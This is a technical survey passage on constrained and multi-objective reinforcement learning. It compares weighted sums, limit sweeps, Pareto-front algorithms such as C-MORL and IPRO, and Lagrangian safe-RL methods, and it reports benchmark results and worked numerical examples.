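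McMahan showed that, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and one limit on the expected cost, an algorithm can get as close as desired to the best deterministic policy in polynomial time. These policies may use the history of the run. The algorithm finds the lowest cost at which the agent can reach a given value, then chooses the highest value whose cost is within the limit. In the tank example, the lowest risk is 0.10 for at least 4 tonnes, with B, and 0.20 for at least 10 tonnes, with C. Only the first is within the limit, so the algorithm selects B, which no weighted sum can do. In longer tasks, the agent tracks how much value it still has to deliver. The algorithm rounds these values to save time but leaves the costs exact, so the resulting policy may lose a little value but never exceeds the limit.

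*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a simpler method, in which the agent trains with a randomised policy and the designer switches off the randomness before deployment. This makes sense when the randomness is a small variation around one action, such as a steering angle. If the trained policy chooses between A and C by coin toss, switching off the randomness leaves only one of the two.

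### How many policies weighted sums miss

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured how much of the Pareto front a weighted sum misses on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine task that Vamplew and colleagues introduced. The front in this version has ten policies, and all except the two at the ends lie in a concave region. Shah and Jeewa compared a weighted sum, Pareto Q-learning, and a score called Chebyshev scalarisation. They ran the weighted sum and the Chebyshev score with 11 weight settings each, and repeated the experiment ten times.

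A policy's Chebyshev score is its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point on any criterion. Choosing the policy with the lowest score can select one in a dent. In the tank example, suppose the ideal is 10 tonnes and no risk, and both criteria are scaled so that the worst action on each has a shortfall of 1. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 1 for C, so B is selected.

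| Method | Policies found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

As in Van Moffaert and Nowé's experiment, the weighted sum found only the two ends of the front. It still reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume, so missing the other eight policies barely lowered this measure. The Chebyshev score did little better, even though it can select policies in dents. A likely reason is that the agent applies the score at every step, and the largest shortfall over a whole run is not the sum of the shortfalls at its steps. Shah and Jeewa also saw both methods find policies early in training and lose them later.

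Shah and Jeewa's second task had three objectives and an unknown front, and the weighted sum did better on it than the Chebyshev score. With 64 weight settings each, the weighted sum found 12 policies and the Chebyshev score found 9, according to their results table, though their text gives 14 and 11. The weighted sum's hypervolume was 46% larger. Most of the weight settings gave no new policy, so much of the computation was wasted. Shah and Jeewa conclude that researchers should move to methods that learn many policies at once. Pareto Q-learning did this best in their first task, but it could not run on the second, which has too many states and actions for its tables.

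Whether the weighted sum failed on Deep Sea Treasure depends on whether the submarine may randomise. The policy that goes to the nearest treasure has a discounted treasure value of 1 and a discounted time penalty of 1, and the policy that goes to the farthest has 18.61 and 8.64. One of the policies between them earns 6.78 with a time penalty of 7.46. A submarine that chose the far treasure in 33% of runs and the near one in the rest would also average 6.78, with an average time penalty of only 3.5. Mixing the two in this way can match the treasure value of every policy between them with a smaller average time penalty, so an operator who cares only about averages needs just these two, which the weighted sum found. The operator would need the other eight to get a medium-sized treasure on every trip.

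## How limits trace a Pareto front, and how a front serves a limit

An operator who sets a limit gets one policy. Solving the problem again for many different limits gives a list of trade-offs to choose from, as a Pareto front does. In 2006, Geibel plotted such lists as curves when he compared four methods for constrained MDPs, although he wanted only a single policy from each method.

### Four methods with one adjustable number each

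Geibel's main test was to maximise value under a stated cap on the probability that a run's cost exceeds a limit. In each method, the designer adjusts one number until the policy is acceptable.

| Method | How it works | What the designer adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | maximises value under a limit on average cost | the average limit |
| Weighted sum | runs Q-learning on ξ × reward − (1 − ξ) × cost | the weight ξ, from 0 to 1 |
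| Enlarged state | adds the cost so far to the state, and penalises the agent for passing the limit | the penalty |
| Recursive constraint | applies Gábor and colleagues' cap in every state | the cap |

The enlarged state must include the cost so far, divided into intervals. With discounting it must also include the time step, because a later cost counts for less. With 20 cost intervals and 100 time steps, a plant with 50 states becomes a problem with 100,000 states. Gábor and colleagues designed the recursive method for minimum gains, such as the food their animal needs to survive. Geibel adapted it to maximum costs by adding a constant to the cost signal at every step, and had to find a suitable cap by trial and error.

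Geibel ran all four methods on 20 randomly generated MDPs with 2 to 50 states and 2 to 4 actions. Actions with a high reward tended to have a high cost, so the two criteria conflicted. The cost limit was a quarter of the theoretical maximum discounted cost. For each method, he varied the adjustable number and plotted the value of each resulting policy against its chance of exceeding the limit. He published the curves for five of the 20 problems, picked as favourable examples, and compared the methods' curves by eye. He judged a curve better if it covered a wider range and had a higher value for the same chance of exceeding the limit.

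The linear program did best, and the weighted sum came close. Geibel found this very surprising, because the linear program can use randomised policies and his weighted sum cannot. He found that the linear program's policies rarely randomised. The theory of constrained MDPs helps to explain this, since with one limit on average cost the best policy needs to randomise in at most one state. Also, a problem with 12 states and 3 actions has 531,441 deterministic policies, so one of them is often close to the best randomised policy. Geibel notes that one can construct problems by hand in which the linear program does clearly better, and the tank with only three actions is one of them.

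The recursive method gave acceptable but less stable results, and the enlarged state did worst. In principle, the enlarged state should have had an advantage, because a controller that remembers past costs can respect a chance limit with less loss of value. Geibel blames the much larger state space and the rounding of costs into intervals, and several learning strategies gave consistently bad results. This is evidence about how hard the enlarged problem is to learn, not about whether memory is useful. McMahan and Zhu later solved enlarged problems of this kind quickly, but they had a known model to plan with.

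Geibel used his curves, which resemble approximate Pareto fronts, to see how flexible each method was. He did not measure how much of the true front they covered, and the designer was supposed to stop at the first suitable policy. The linear program's curve may not follow the front it appears to show, because the program varies a limit on average cost while the plot shows the chance of exceeding a fixed limit. Tightening the limit on average cost from 10 to 5 could replace a policy that costs 10 in every run with one that costs 1,000 in one run out of 200 and nothing in the rest. The average would fall, but the chance of exceeding a limit of 25 would rise from zero to 0.5%.

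### Why the best policy within a limit is on the front

When the limit applies to the same cost that the front measures, the policy with the highest value among those whose cost is at most d is on the Pareto front, provided that ties are broken by lowest cost. A policy that dominated it would have no higher cost, so it would also respect the limit. It would then need either a higher value, which is impossible because the chosen policy has the highest value within the limit, or the same value at a lower cost, which the tie-break rules out.

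Conversely, every policy on the front is optimal under a limit equal to its own cost, because any policy with a higher value within that limit would dominate it. Sweeping the limit over all possible costs therefore finds every trade-off on the front, including those in dents. In the tank example, limits of 0, 0.10 and 0.20 on the error risk select A, B and C in turn, although no weighted sum selects B.

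The tie-break is necessary. Suppose the tank had a fourth action, D, which yields 4 tonnes like B but has an error risk of 0.07. Under a limit of 0.10, B and D have the same value, and a solver that ignores ties may return B even though D dominates it. Optimisation researchers have used this approach since 1971 and call it the ε-constraint method. They call a result like B weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better on every criterion. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) explains that one can check for full Pareto optimality by testing whether the same solution is optimal when each criterion in turn is the objective and the others are limited to the values already reached. *Adaptive Methods for Multiobjective Unit Commitment* (2025), which deals with scheduling power stations, adds that a unique solution needs no such check, but that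 uniqueness can be hard to verify.

Choosing the limits becomes harder as the number of criteria grows. With two criteria and ten values for the limit, there are ten problems to solve. With nine criteria, eight need limits, and ten values for each give 100 million combinations. If the limits in a combination are too strict, no solution exists.

The argument also assumes that the solver finds the best policy within each limit. If the tank's controller must be deterministic and the designer enforces the limit of 0.10 with a Lagrange multiplier, training still ends at A or C, so the sweep misses B, as a sweep over weights does. If the controller may randomise, the front has no dents, and the main advantage of sweeping limits is that the designer can choose how closely to space the results.

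### Filling the gaps in a front

Two recent algorithms use limits to build fronts without trying every combination. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present C-MORL, which starts from a rough front and uses limits to fill in the sparse parts. It has four steps:

1. Train a few policies in parallel, each on a fixed weighted sum, and also keep some policies from earlier in their training.
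2. Discard the dominated policies and select those in the emptiest parts of the front, together with the best policy for each single objective.
3. From each selected policy, improve one objective at a time while limiting how far the others may fall. Store every policy reached on the way, then select again.
4. When a user states a preference, look up the stored policy that suits it best.

The algorithm measures emptiness around a policy by taking the gap between its two neighbours on each objective, dividing it by that objective's range, and adding the results. Suppose the front so far is (0, 10), (1, 9), (2, 8), (6, 5) and (10, 0), with higher numbers better. The policy at (1, 9) scores 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the one at (6, 5) scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so the algorithm works on (6, 5) first.

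The third step improves one objective while keeping each of the others above a fraction β of its latest value. With β = 0.9, the agent at (6, 5) starts by improving the first objective while keeping the second above 4.5. If the second objective falls to 4.5, the next minimum is 4.05, so the policy can move gradually along the front. The rule works only for positive returns. If an objective is at −10, its minimum is 0.9 × −10 = −9, so the policy would have to improve that objective even though the rule is meant to allow a loss.

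Liu and colleagues also give a stricter rule that sets each minimum at or above the next-lower value already on the front. From (6, 5), the second objective would have to stay above 0. No stored policy could then dominate a new policy at (8, 3), because the only one with more than 6 on the first objective has 0 on the second. Their proof compares the new policy only with stored policies, so it does not show that the new policy is on the true front. In practice they use β, because the strict rule can exclude useful policies and requires re-evaluating the whole set at every step.

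C-MORL had the highest hypervolume on all ten test tasks, which had two to nine objectives and included simulated robots and the heating of buildings, but several of its leads are within the margin of error. On a two-objective task with a four-legged robot, for example, it scored 3.13 ± 0.20 and the best rival 3.10 ± 0.25. The largest lead over the best rival in the results tables is 18%, on a hopping robot with three objectives, although the paper's introduction gives a figure of up to 35%. Tests of the individual parts are also inconclusive. Choosing policies in sparse areas gave a hypervolume of 4.10 ± 0.14, compared with 3.91 ± 0.31 for choosing at random, and changing β from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference.

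C-MORL's clearest advantage is speed when there are many objectives. Its running time grows linearly with the number of objectives, and three of the five methods compared with it failed to finish the nine-objective task within 100 hours. But the number of policies needed to cover a front at a given spacing can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. C-MORL stays fast because it does not guarantee that it will cover the front, and a user cannot tell from its output how large the remaining gaps are.

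### A front with a known error

The other algorithm, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), does provide such a guarantee. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) introduces IPRO, which repeatedly rules out regions where no undiscovered trade-off can lie. It first finds the best and worst values of each objective separately, which gives a box that contains the whole front. It then picks a point in the box and uses a solver to look for a Pareto-optimal policy that beats this point on every objective. If the solver finds one, IPRO rules out everything worse than the new policy, as well as everything better than it on every objective. If the solver fails, no policy beats the chosen point on every objective, so IPRO rules out the region that would.

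Suppose each action in the tank example gets one safety point for every percentage point its error risk is below 20%. A then has 0 tonnes and 20 points, B has 4 and 10, and C has 10 and 0. The algorithm finds A and C first, because each is best on one objective. An undiscovered policy could reach at most 10 tonnes and 20 points, the corner (10, 20). Distance here is the largest difference on any one objective, so A is the known policy nearest that corner, at a distance of 10.

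- The algorithm first asks for a policy that beats (0, 0), and the solver returns B. The best results still possible are now (4, 20) and (10, 10), and the larger of their distances to the nearest known policy is 6.
- It next asks for more than 4 tonnes with more than 0 points. No deterministic policy achieves this, and the largest distance falls to 4.
- Finally it asks for more than 0 tonnes with more than 10 points. This also fails, the distance falls to zero, and the front is complete.

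The largest remaining distance is an upper bound on the error at every stage, so a user can stop as soon as the front is accurate enough. The bound never rises, and for any tolerance τ above zero the algorithm finishes in a finite number of steps. Röpke and colleagues also give the largest number of steps it can need. Let Nⱼ be the range of objective j divided by τ, rounded up. Then

number of steps ≤ N₁ × N₂ × … − (N₁ − 1) × (N₂ − 1) × …

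If the tolerance is a tenth of each range, every Nⱼ is 10. The bound is then 100 − 81 = 19 steps for two objectives, 271 for three, 3,439 for four and about 613 million for nine. These are worst cases, but each step may require training an agent, so the guarantee is practical for only a few objectives.

Each step can solve a constrained MDP that maximises the sum of all the objectives, with the chosen point plus the tolerance as the minimum for each objective. A policy that dominated the solution would also meet every minimum and would have a larger sum, so no such policy exists and the step needs no separate tie-break. When the model is known and finite and policies may randomise, each step takes polynomial time. For deterministic policies with memory, a single step is NP-hard.

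In their experiments, Röpke and colleagues looked for deterministic policies by training agents to maximise a variant of the Chebyshev score, measured from the chosen point, rather than by solving constrained MDPs. They tried three learning algorithms for this training and compared them with Pareto Conditioned Networks, which assume that actions have no random effects, and with two methods based on weighted sums, GPI-LS and Envelope. The table shows the distance from the worst-covered policy on the front to the nearest policy found, so lower is better.

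| Method | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3) | MO-Reacher (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

The weighted sums did badly on Deep Sea Treasure, whose front has dents, and best on Minecart, whose designers intended a front without any. IPRO with PPO or A2C did reasonably well everywhere, but the version with DQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks, had the largest error on Minecart and the second largest on MO-Reacher. A likely reason is that the DQN agent picks each action by combining the rewards it has earned so far in a run with its estimates of future rewards, while the score uses averages over runs. The theoretical guarantee assumes a solver that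 never misses a policy. Röpke and colleagues have a procedure for correcting mistakes that later results reveal, but an undetected mistake makes the reported bound too optimistic. IPRO also tended to need more training data than the other methods, because it learns one policy at a time.

### Using a front to meet a limit

If a front includes the limited quantity as an objective, an operator can meet a limit by choosing a policy from the front. The chemical plant's front consists of Cautious (50 tonnes and no explosions per thousand runs), Moderate (80 and 2) and Aggressive (100 and 20). With a limit of five explosions, the operator picks Moderate, and if the limit later changes to one, the operator can switch to Cautious without new training. If the limit applies to the average and randomising between runs is acceptable, the operator can do slightly better by choosing Aggressive in one run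 out of six and Moderate in the rest, which yields 83.3 tonnes with exactly five explosions per thousand runs on average.

If an approximate front has an error of at most ε, then for every policy on the true front, some stored policy is within ε of it on each objective. The stored policy may therefore be up to ε higher on the limited objective, which can put it above the limit. Suppose a learner has found A and a policy that produces 4 tonnes with an error risk of 0.105, but not B. The front is accurate to within half a percentage point of risk, yet under a limit of 0.10 the only permitted policy is A, which produces nothing. In general, the value of the best stored policy within a limit d is at most ε below that of the best possible policy within the stricter limit d − ε. This guarantee is weak where a small change in the limit makes a large difference to value.

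A designer who needs only one policy can search for the right preference without building the front. *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) treats the reward and each cost as separate objectives. While learning policies, the agent also learns which preference among the objectives makes it respect the limits. The framework leaves open how to improve the policy for a given preference and how to change the preference.

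The Lagrangian method is one way of making these choices. It expresses the preference as a set of weights, has the agent maximise the weighted sum, and raises the weight on any cost that exceeds its limit. A multiplier of λ = 4, for instance, puts a fifth of the total weight on reward and four fifths on cost. Other choices give new algorithms, and Huang and colleagues report that these perform better. One of them learns a set of policies that respect the constraints, for cases where the designer does not know the exact limit in advance. Researchers have also applied ideas from safe reinforcement learning directly to resource gathering, a standard multi-objective test task.

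### Walking along an exact front

If the model is known and policies may randomise, one can compute the front exactly. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) does this for discounted returns. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) does it for average costs per step, which suit systems that run continuously. Both methods rely on the fact that the achievable results form a solid with flat faces, and the front is part of its surface. A deterministic policy achieves the result at each corner, and the policies at neighbouring corners choose different actions in only one state.

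One can therefore find one corner by solving an ordinary MDP, then move from corner to corner by changing the action in one state at a time. A plant with 1,000 states and 3 actions has 3¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies, but each corner has at most 2,000 neighbours to check.

When a limit falls between two corners, the best policy randomises only in the state where the two corner policies differ. Luo and Pappas give the exact probability. To get a fraction b of the first policy's result and 1 − b of the second's, the controller should take the first policy's action in that state with probability

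α = b·ν₁ / (b·ν₁ + (1 − b)·ν₂)

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the shares of time that the two policies spend in the state. If the first policy spends 10% of its time there and the second 30%, an equal mixture of the results requires α = 0.25, not 0.5.

Luo and Pappas applied this to a sensor that reports the position of an unstable mechanical arm over an unreliable radio link. The sensor should keep the receiver's error low but transmit rarely to save energy. At each corner of the front, the sensor transmits if at least a certain time has passed since the last successful report. Moving to the next corner changes this waiting time by one step, so they could compute the whole front without solving any MDP.

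The example also shows that sweeping over weights can be wasteful. When 30% of transmissions succeeded, the same rule was optimal for every weight on transmissions between 108.7 and 178.1, so trying several weights in this range would only find that rule again. In a variant where the cost of transmitting rose non-linearly, the best policy lay between two corners, and no weighted sum would have it as its only optimum.

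These results hold for finite problems in which the system settles into a single group of recurring states under every policy. They do not help a designer who requires deterministic policies, because a deterministic policy in a dent is not at a corner of the front they describe. They also do not carry over directly to neural networks that learn from experience.

### Why one cannot filter a front over rewards for safety

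Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that learning the Pareto front over the rewards and then deleting every policy that breaks a safety limit does not generally work, because an unsafe policy may dominate a safe one.

Suppose policy X earns (3, 3) on two rewards and has no cost, while policy Y earns (4, 4) but breaks the cost limit. Y dominates X, so the front over the rewards contains only Y. Deleting Y for breaking the limit leaves nothing, although X meets the limit and is the right answer. If low cost were a third objective, neither policy would dominate the other, so both would be on the front and deleting Y would leave X. Filtering worked for the chemical plant because explosions were already one of the front's objectives.

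This remedy works in general. Suppose a safe policy is not dominated on the rewards by any other safe policy. Any policy that dominates it on the enlarged list of objectives must have an equal or lower cost, so that policy is also safe and must have the same rewards. The enlarged front therefore always contains a safe policy with those rewards. It may also contain safe policies that are there only because their cost is even lower than the limit requires, so after deleting the unsafe policies, the designer has to compare the rest again on the rewards alone.

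The front must also use the same measure of cost as the limit. If X costs 10 in every run, and Y costs 1,000 in one run out of a hundred and nothing in the others, both have an average cost of 10. Y then dominates X if its return is higher, so X is dropped even from a front that includes average cost. If a limit on the chance of a high cost then rules out Y, nothing is left on the front, even though X would have met the limit.

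Each cost added as an objective also makes the front larger. If the limit is fixed, it is more efficient to enforce it during training and learn only the front among the policies that satisfy it. Li and colleagues do this with algorithms designed to stay safe during learning.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024) turns the objectives into constraints. At each update, its method, CoMOGA, estimates how much each objective could gain from a small change to the policy, and multiplies this by the user's weight for that objective to set a minimum gain. If the first objective could gain 10 and has a weight of 1, and the second could gain 4 and has a weight of 0.5, the update should raise them by at least 10 and 2. The method then looks for the smallest change that achieves these gains and keeps every cost within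 its limit, and scales it down if it is too large for the estimates to be reliable. If the policy already exceeds a limit, the update ignores the objectives and only corrects the violation. A single neural network learns to imitate the results for many weights, so a user can change preferences after training.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on walking robots and on robots that navigate around obstacles. It met every limit and had the highest hypervolume on all these tasks. Huang and colleagues' method did about as well on a four-legged robot but worse on a two-legged one, and it broke a limit on at least one navigation task. Kim and colleagues argue that adjusting the policy and the preference at the same time makes training unstable, as it does in the Lagrangian method.

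The CoMOGA paper acknowledges that its method may cover only a narrow part of the front, because its updates avoid lowering any objective. Once a policy is on the front, an agent can reach another trade-off only by lowering at least one objective. C-MORL allows this by letting the other objectives fall by up to a tenth at each step while it improves one.

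## How well trained agents keep their limits, during and after learning

Most theorems about limits and fronts assume a solver that finds the best policy. Training a neural network to control a simulated robot isn't guaranteed to find it, so researchers have to test whether the trained agent respects its limit. They usually run the agent for many episodes on a standard task and report its average total reward and average total cost per episode. The agent passes if its average cost is below a stated limit, very often 25. In tasks where each step in a hazardous area costs 1, this allows an average of 25 such steps per episode.

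OpenAI's Safety Gym made this kind of test common in 2019. In its tasks, a simulated robot crosses a floor with hazards to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Safety-Gymnasium (2023) added walking and running robots with a speed limit, and HASARD (2025) uses a first-person video game in which the agent sees only images.

### Comparing automatic multipliers with an empirical front

A low cost is hard to judge without knowing how much reward was possible at that cost. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed Lagrange multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs per multiplier, and plotted average return against average cost to get an empirical Pareto front. They scaled the updates so that a multiplier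 of 1 gave reward and cost equal influence in every task.

They then set two limits per task and trained agents that adjust the multiplier automatically, either by the ordinary rule or with PID control. For comparison, they trained agents with a fixed multiplier, read from the front for each limit. The table shows the average return, followed by the average cost, for four of the tasks.

| Task and limit | Fixed multiplier | Ordinary rule | PID control |
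|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 43.4, cost 3.9 | 42.4, cost 9.6 | 41.3, cost 4.1 |
| Circle, 25 | 45.2, cost 4.8 | 41.8, cost 19.9 | 46.1, cost 23.4 |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8, cost 8.5 | 6.6, cost 9.1 | 22.3, cost 27.5 |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8, cost 25.5 | 22.8, cost 25.5 | 24.7, cost 30.8 |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292, cost 6.3 | 1,683, cost 24.5 | 1,444, cost 26.6 |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980, cost 429 | 1,683, cost 358 | 1,713, cost 347 |
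| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,862, cost 4.8 | 2,746, cost 22.3 | 2,965, cost 16.8 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089, cost 284 | 2,940, cost 315 | 3,366, cost 387 |

The ordinary rule kept the average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and limit. Its four misses were small, and the largest was a cost of 27.8 against a limit of 25. PID control met the limit in nine combinations and sometimes missed by much more, as on Goal with a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of the PID constants, which left out the term that reacts to how fast the cost is changing. With that setting, a cost 17 above the limit adds only about 0.0017 to the multiplier per update, or about 3 over all of training, so the multiplier may have risen too slowly.

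The automatic methods came closer to the Pareto front at some limits than at others. On Goal with a limit of 25, the ordinary rule earned 4% less reward than the fixed multiplier at the same cost. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, it earned 28% less at a slightly higher cost, but the fixed-multiplier runs varied so much that this difference is uncertain.

The fixed multiplier was also unreliable. It met the limit in only nine cases, and on Circle it used less than a fifth of a budget of 25, which Spoor and colleagues attribute to the smoothing of their curves. On a four-legged robot with a limit of 25, its average return was −2,602, while both automatic methods exceeded 3,300. Even a designer who has already tried 25 multipliers may therefore do better to use a method that adjusts the multiplier automatically.

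### Why one limit per task is a poor test

Under the ordinary rule, raising the limit from 10 to 25 more than tripled the return on Goal but made almost no difference on Circle. On Hopper, raising the limit from 25 to 400 left the return at 1,683, even though the agent used most of the extra budget.

The slopes of the fronts help explain this. On Circle, the front is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it, so a limit is tight below 20 and slack above it. On a task where the robot presses buttons, the slope is roughly constant. Hopper's front is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again after that. The last steep part is surprising, because exact maximisation of a weighted sum would never select policies where the front curves inward. Those points are probably the result of imperfect training or smoothing.

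The choice of limit can also affect which method looks best. Among methods that met the limit, the ordinary rule had the highest return on three of the four navigation tasks when the limit was 10, and PID control did on three of the four when it was 25. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at least one limit in a steep part of the front and one in a flat part, such as 15 and 40 for Goal.

Individual training runs can also exceed the limit when the average over runs does not. On Hopper with a limit of 25, the ordinary rule had an average cost of 24.5 with a standard deviation of 6.2 between runs. If the runs are spread evenly around the average, nearly half of them produced an agent that exceeds the limit, so an operator who trains only one agent has almost a one-in-two chance of getting such an agent. Training with a stricter limit than the real one would lower that chance, at some loss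 of reward.

### Which methods stay under the limit

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison with *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs the simulation on graphics processors at 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium. They tested seven safe methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs each and a limit of 25. The table shows on how many tasks each method stayed within the limit. The last column counts the cases, out of 24, in which the method earned the most reward among those that stayed within it.

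| Method | How it treats cost | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjusts a multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| PPO-PID | adjusts a multiplier with PID control | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | shows the agent its remaining budget | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| P3O | raises a penalty after violations | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
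| FOCOPS | bounds the cost of each small update | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| CRPO | alternates between reward and cost | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the safest, staying within the limit in 23 of 24 cases, but it earned the most reward in only two of them. P3O earned the most in eight cases and broke the limit in seven. PPOCost kept to the limit on seven of the easiest tasks but on only two of the hardest. This drop fits Geibel and Wysotzki's criticism of fixed penalties, because a penalty that is large enough for a few hazards may be too small for many.

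The level 1 results are weaker evidence than they seem, because on two of those tasks even PPO stayed under the limit of 25, so the limit did not restrict any of the algorithms. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the limit for PPO-Lagrangian, lowering it from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

The ranking also depends on tuning. On the block-pushing task, changing one general PPO setting raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, more than FOCOPS earned. Results from only a few runs can also be misleading. The 95% confidence interval for a final score was about ±90% of the average with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give very similar results, but the next 17 didn't match them.

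Learning from images was harder still. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, with or without a limit. On the other three, the safe methods earned less reward than they did with direct measurements and kept to the limit less reliably.

### Raising the multiplier before the limit is reached

The ordinary rule lowers the multiplier whenever the cost is below the limit, however close it is. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that can react earlier. After each batch of runs, it adds the average cost to a weighted average of the cost, in which runs with a high reward after the cost penalty count for more. The multiplier becomes positive when this sum exceeds the limit.

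If all runs cost the same, the penalty therefore starts once the cost per run passes half the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and every run costs 14. The two averages add up to 28, which is 3 above the limit. With Yu and colleagues' setting, the multiplier is then 0.3. The ordinary rule would still be lowering the multiplier, because 14 is below the limit.

The rule was tested on five simulated robots with speed limits. Among PPO-based methods that met the cost limit, the method using this rule earned the highest reward on four robots. On the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant, it earned 3,200 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,206. The speed limit reduced the method's reward relative to PPO without a limit, by amounts ranging from 3% on Swimmer to 56% on HalfCheetah.

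The clearest gain came during training. On Ant, the cost exceeded the limit in 38.7% of updates with PPO-Lagrangian and in 6.7% with the new rule. On a two-legged robot, the share fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. Starting the penalty earlier explains only part of this gain, because with a simpler rule that always started it at half the limit, for runs of equal cost, the cost still exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant. On Swimmer, the cost exceeded the limit in 27.1% of updates even with the new rule.

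On HASARD, only the new method met the cost limit in all 18 combinations of task and difficulty. PPO with PID control met it in nine, but never exceeded it by more than 5%. One of its failures was a cost of 5.03 against a limit of 5, so counting passes and failures exaggerates the difference between the methods. The comparison also used older, archived runs for the other methods. In one task the new method earned a reward of 19.5, twice that of PPO without a limit, so part of its advantage may not come from how it handles cost.

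### Budgets that change after training

A robot may have to work under a different budget each day, or in a place it has never seen. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that adapt without further training. The agent is a neural network with fixed weights that reads its remaining budget and a record of its earlier episodes on the new task. It learned to adapt by imitating a teacher that searches for the hidden goal or speed limit, taking more risks when more budget remains, and then uses what it found.

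Such an agent has learned to react to exceeding its cost budget, but nothing forces it to react enough. Kwon and colleagues therefore added a Lagrange multiplier that keeps changing after training. If an episode goes over budget, the multiplier rises, and in the next episode the agent is less likely to choose actions with a high predicted cost. The new agent had a lower average cost than the original in all five test environments, but also a lower final return in four, with the largest drop, 18%, on Ant. Compared with the same network with the multiplier held at zero, the changing multiplier lowered the average cost in four environments but raised it on Ant, so it does not explain the new agent's lower cost there.

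When budgets vary, the average cost alone can be misleading, because an agent can overspend small budgets and underspend large ones. Kwon and colleagues also report how often an episode exceeds its budget and by how much:

average excess = share of episodes over budget × average overrun in those episodes

On Ant, the multiplier method exceeded the budget in 18% of episodes and the original agent in 36%. In those episodes, the average overrun was about 12 for the multiplier method and 6 for the original agent, so the average excess across all episodes was about 2.2 for both. On HalfCheetah, the multiplier method had a lower average cost but went over budget more often. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a given history, a higher multiplier never raises the predicted cost of the next action. This does not guarantee that the agent meets its budget, because its actions also affect later costs,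 which the prediction does not include.

### Breaking the limit in order to learn it

An agent that meets its limit at the end of training may have exceeded it many times while learning. Tomilin and colleagues measured this as the average excess over all of training, divided by the limit. Of the four methods they compared on the level 1 tasks, P3O learned fastest on average. Among the tasks where any method exceeded the limit, P3O had the largest excess on all but one. On a task where a humanoid robot must stay under a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the limit. Two other methods also exceeded the limit during training, although all four met it at the end.

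Outside a simulator, an agent that breaks its limit in training can do real harm. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* raises this objection to Geibel and Wysotzki's method, in which the agent has to enter error states repeatedly before it can estimate their risk well enough to avoid them.

García and Fernández tested a version of the method on several tasks. When parking a simulated car, it performed best with a high weight on value, but it kept crashing into the wall. In a business simulation where the error was bankruptcy, the company went bankrupt too rarely for the agent to learn the risk at all. These tests used three fixed weights instead of Geibel and Wysotzki's search for the right one, so they are better evidence of how hard it is to estimate risk than of how well the complete algorithm works.

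García and Fernández's alternative starts from a policy that is safe but not very good. The agent first imitates this policy and stores the situations it encounters. It then adds small random changes to its actions and keeps those that work better. Whenever it reaches a situation unlike any it has stored, it goes back to the original policy.

With very small changes, the car never crashed but hardly improved. The setting with the highest total reward averaged 79 crashes in 500 attempts. The method also depends on conditions staying the same. When García and Fernández increased the random error in the steering after the imitation stage, the car collided repeatedly even without deliberate exploration.

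### Learning in a simulator or from a model

One reply to the objection is that the agent can make its mistakes in a simulator. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, accept this for methods like Geibel and Wysotzki's if the simulation is accurate. Many real systems have no accurate simulation, so the agent has to be safe while it learns.

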